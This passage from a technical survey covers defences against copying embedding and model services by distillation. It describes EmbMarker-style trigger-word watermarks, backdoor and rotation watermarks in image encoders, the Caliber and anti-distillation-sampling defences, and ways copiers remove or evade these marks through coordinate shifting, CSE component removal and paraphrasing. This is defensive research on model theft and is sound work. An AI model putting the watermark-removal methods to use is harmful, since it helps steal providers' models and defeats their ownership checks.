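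The copiers in the trial first aligned their two accounts by sending the same 10,000 images through both and training a linear model to convert one account's vectors to the other's coordinates. These shared queries use up the budget. With ten accounts of 10,000 queries each, none would remain for new images. A copier might avoid shared queries by training one student with a separate final linear layer for each account, so that data from every account could train the layers below it.

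B4B's tests of how the defense affects legitimate customers used classifiers, and it may harm search more. Shuffling coordinates preserves the angles between vectors, but a general affine map changes them, which changes the order of search results. A company that indexes a broad document collection might also cover as much of the embedding space as someone copying the model, and so receive noisy embeddings. Its departments could not combine vectors from separate accounts, because each account's vectors are transformed differently.

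### EmbMarker: a signal that the student learns

A watermark leaves the service usable and lets the owner recognise a copy later. *Are You Copying My Model?* (Peng, Yi and colleagues, 2023) presents EmbMarker, a watermark for text encoders that relies on regression copying systematic offsets.

The provider secretly chooses 20 moderately common trigger words and a target vector t. If a text contains no trigger word, the service returns the true vector f. Otherwise it returns

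(1 − q)f + qt, rescaled to length one

where q is a quarter of the number of different trigger words in the text, up to a maximum of 1. If f and t are perpendicular, one trigger word gives the returned vector a cosine of 0.32 with the target, and four make the two identical. Because the shift always accompanies the same words, a student can predict it, and squared error rewards the student for doing so.

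The provider tests a suspect service in four steps.

1. Write one set of texts that each consist of four trigger words, and another set that each consist of four other words.
2. Request embeddings of both sets from the suspect service.
3. Compute the cosine between each embedding and the target vector.
4. Compare the two sets of cosines with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how likely such different sets would be if both came from the same distribution. A p-value below 0.005 counts as evidence of copying.

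Peng and colleagues added the watermark to vectors from an OpenAI embedding service, then trained a BERT-based student with MSE to copy the watermarked vectors. The table shows customers' classification accuracy and the difference in average cosine similarity between the two sets of test texts.

| Text collection | Accuracy, unmarked | Accuracy, marked | Gap, copy of unmarked service | Gap, copy of marked service | p-value, marked |
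|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 93.8% | 93.6% | −0.001 | 0.041 | below 10⁻⁵ |
| MIND (news) | 77.3% | 77.3% | −0.008 | 0.046 | below 10⁻⁵ |
| AG News | 93.7% | 93.7% | 0.007 | 0.129 | below 10⁻⁹ |
| Enron (email) | 94.7% | 94.8% | −0.002 | 0.062 | below 10⁻⁶ |

All four marked copies failed the test, and none of the unmarked ones did. The gaps are small, though, given that the marked service returns exactly the target vector for texts with four trigger words. Such texts were rare or absent among the copier's queries, so the student had to extrapolate from texts with one or two trigger words. The mark also appeared in small, medium and large BERT students.

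These accuracy figures do not measure how much search gets worse for customers. Two unrelated documents that share a trigger word move closer together because both move towards the target. The test also requires access to the suspect model, so it can expose a rival that sells embeddings but not someone who uses a copy privately.

### Attacks on the watermark and repairs

A copier can defeat the original test by shifting every coordinate of the copy's vectors by one position. The angles between the copy's vectors stay the same, but the provider's stored target no longer matches. Peng and colleagues responded by using the embedding of a secret text as the target. At test time the provider asks the suspect service to embed that text and compares the service's other embeddings with the result, so the target shifts along with them. This version still detected all four copies, with gaps of 0.025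 to 0.086, and the same reasoning applies to any transformation that preserves angles and distances.

*WARDEN* (2024) attacked the watermark before training the student. Its method, CSE, looks for suspicious vectors in the copier's collection and removes their shared component, the target vector. The paper's proposed defense uses several target vectors instead of one. More targets made the watermark harder to remove, but a copier who obtained the target vectors could still erase it.

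*RegionMarker* (2025) reports that CSE reduced one watermark's cosine gap from 0.25 to 0.003, and the test no longer detected the copy. Classification accuracy fell only from 93.6% to 92.7%. Another watermark was still detectable after the same attack, with a gap of about 0.2.

*Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) argues that EmbMarker and WARDEN may remain vulnerable because both depend on trigger words. A copier could remove some of the triggers by paraphrasing each text before submitting it. *RegionMarker* therefore marks regions of the embedding space instead of words. A paraphrase has nearly the same meaning as the original text, so its embedding usually stays in the same region and the service still adds the mark.

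Work on such repairs has continued. *From Essence to Defense* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a watermark that adapts to the meaning of a text. *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposes one based on the geometry of the embedding space.

In all these designs, the student easily learns a mark that follows a simple rule, but the copier may find and remove it. If the rule is too complicated for the copier to find, the student may average it out as it would noise.

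### Watermarks in image encoders

A watermark also fails if the copier's queries never trigger it. *Can't Steal?* tested a backdoor that makes an encoder misbehave when a particular pattern appears in an image. On CIFAR10, the pattern worked 99.8% of the time on the teacher but only 13.0% on a Cont-Steal copy, compared with 9.5% on an encoder without the backdoor. The copy was trained on images without the pattern, so its training data had no examples of the teacher's response to it. Some trace of the backdoor may have survived on SVHN, where the pattern worked 30.3% of the time on the copy and 10.3% on the unmarked encoder. EmbMarker avoids the problem by using words found in ordinary texts as triggers.

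Dziedzic and colleagues built a watermark into the encoder's ordinary vectors. They trained the encoder together with a small network that predicts from a vector whether the image was rotated by less or more than 180 degrees. To test a suspect encoder, the owner feeds its vectors for rotated images to the same small network. If the suspect encoder is unrelated, the network's accuracy is about 50%, the same as guessing.

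Students trained with MSE on unaltered CIFAR10 images scored 54.6% after 10,000 queries and 61.0% after 50,000. With house-number images as queries, they scored 55.4% and 58.8%. These margins are small but statistically clear over many test images. If the copier happened to rotate images during training, an MSE student's score rose to 76.5%.

The owner has to retrain an existing encoder to add this mark. Dziedzic and colleagues also assume that honestly trained encoders will not reveal the rotation in the same way and that a copier cannot guess which alteration the owner chose. But a copier may not need to guess, because the small network relies on the teacher's coordinates being in their original order. Shuffling the copy's coordinates should bring the network's score back towards 50%, just as shifting them defeated the first version of EmbMarker. The owner would then need a test that does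 not depend on fixed coordinates.

### Two 2026 proposals for scores and text

*Caliber* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) addresses services that return a score for each class or answer. The provider adds Gaussian noise to the logits it sends to accounts that a detector has flagged. It first measures the median gap between the two highest logits, then uses a fitted curve to choose the noise level that will keep a target share of the model's normal accuracy, such as 75%. Across more than thirty combinations of model and dataset, accuracy was within about 1% of the target on average.

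In one trial, the noise reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 64.0% to 47.2%. Three students trained on its noisy answers scored 49.3% to 51.5%, better than the noisy service but clearly below the 59.7% to 61.0% scored by students trained without the defence. Averaging 16 answers per image restored almost all the lost accuracy. Repeating queries did not help when the service always used the same noise for a given image.

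Students trained with KL divergence can retain some of the error from noise no matter how many inputs they train on, because converting logits to probabilities turns zero-mean noise into a bias. Suppose the gap between two logits is 2, which gives the first class a probability of 0.88. If noise makes the gap 0 or 4 with equal probability, the first class's probability becomes 0.50 or 0.98, which average 0.74. A student that matches embeddings with squared error avoids this bias because it doesn't convert them to probabilities.

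Caliber's calibration does not extend directly to embeddings, because they have no highest-scoring class and no single measure of accuracy. Caliber also proves that, for a single input, no way of combining repeated answers can guarantee a smaller expected squared error than plain averaging. This theorem holds for embedding coordinates as well as logits. Wang and colleagues state that it does not limit copying as a whole, because a student also combines information from different inputs.

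*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to protect generated text and images from copying. A generative model uses random numbers to produce each answer. The method groups queries by meaning and uses the same random numbers for every account's first query in a group, a new shared set for every account's second query, and so on. Each account still receives independent answers from the model's usual distribution, but a copier who sends similar queries from many accounts gets similar answers and learns less from them.

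With a large language model as the teacher, students trained on these answers scored 5 to 13 points lower on mathematics and programming tests than students trained on ordinary samples. They still improved a great deal, and one student's score on school mathematics problems rose from 43.6% to 62.7%, compared with 73.4% under ordinary sampling. The method assumes that the copier uses many accounts to target a narrow skill and does not know how the provider groups the queries. Diao and colleagues note that a copier who worked out the grouping could send all similar queries through one account.

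The method does not apply to an ordinary embedding service, which uses no random numbers and returns the same vector for a text every time. A provider that already added random noise could share it across accounts in the same way, so opening more accounts would not help a copier average it out. But the copier could still average over many queries from one account, and customers would still receive noisy vectors.
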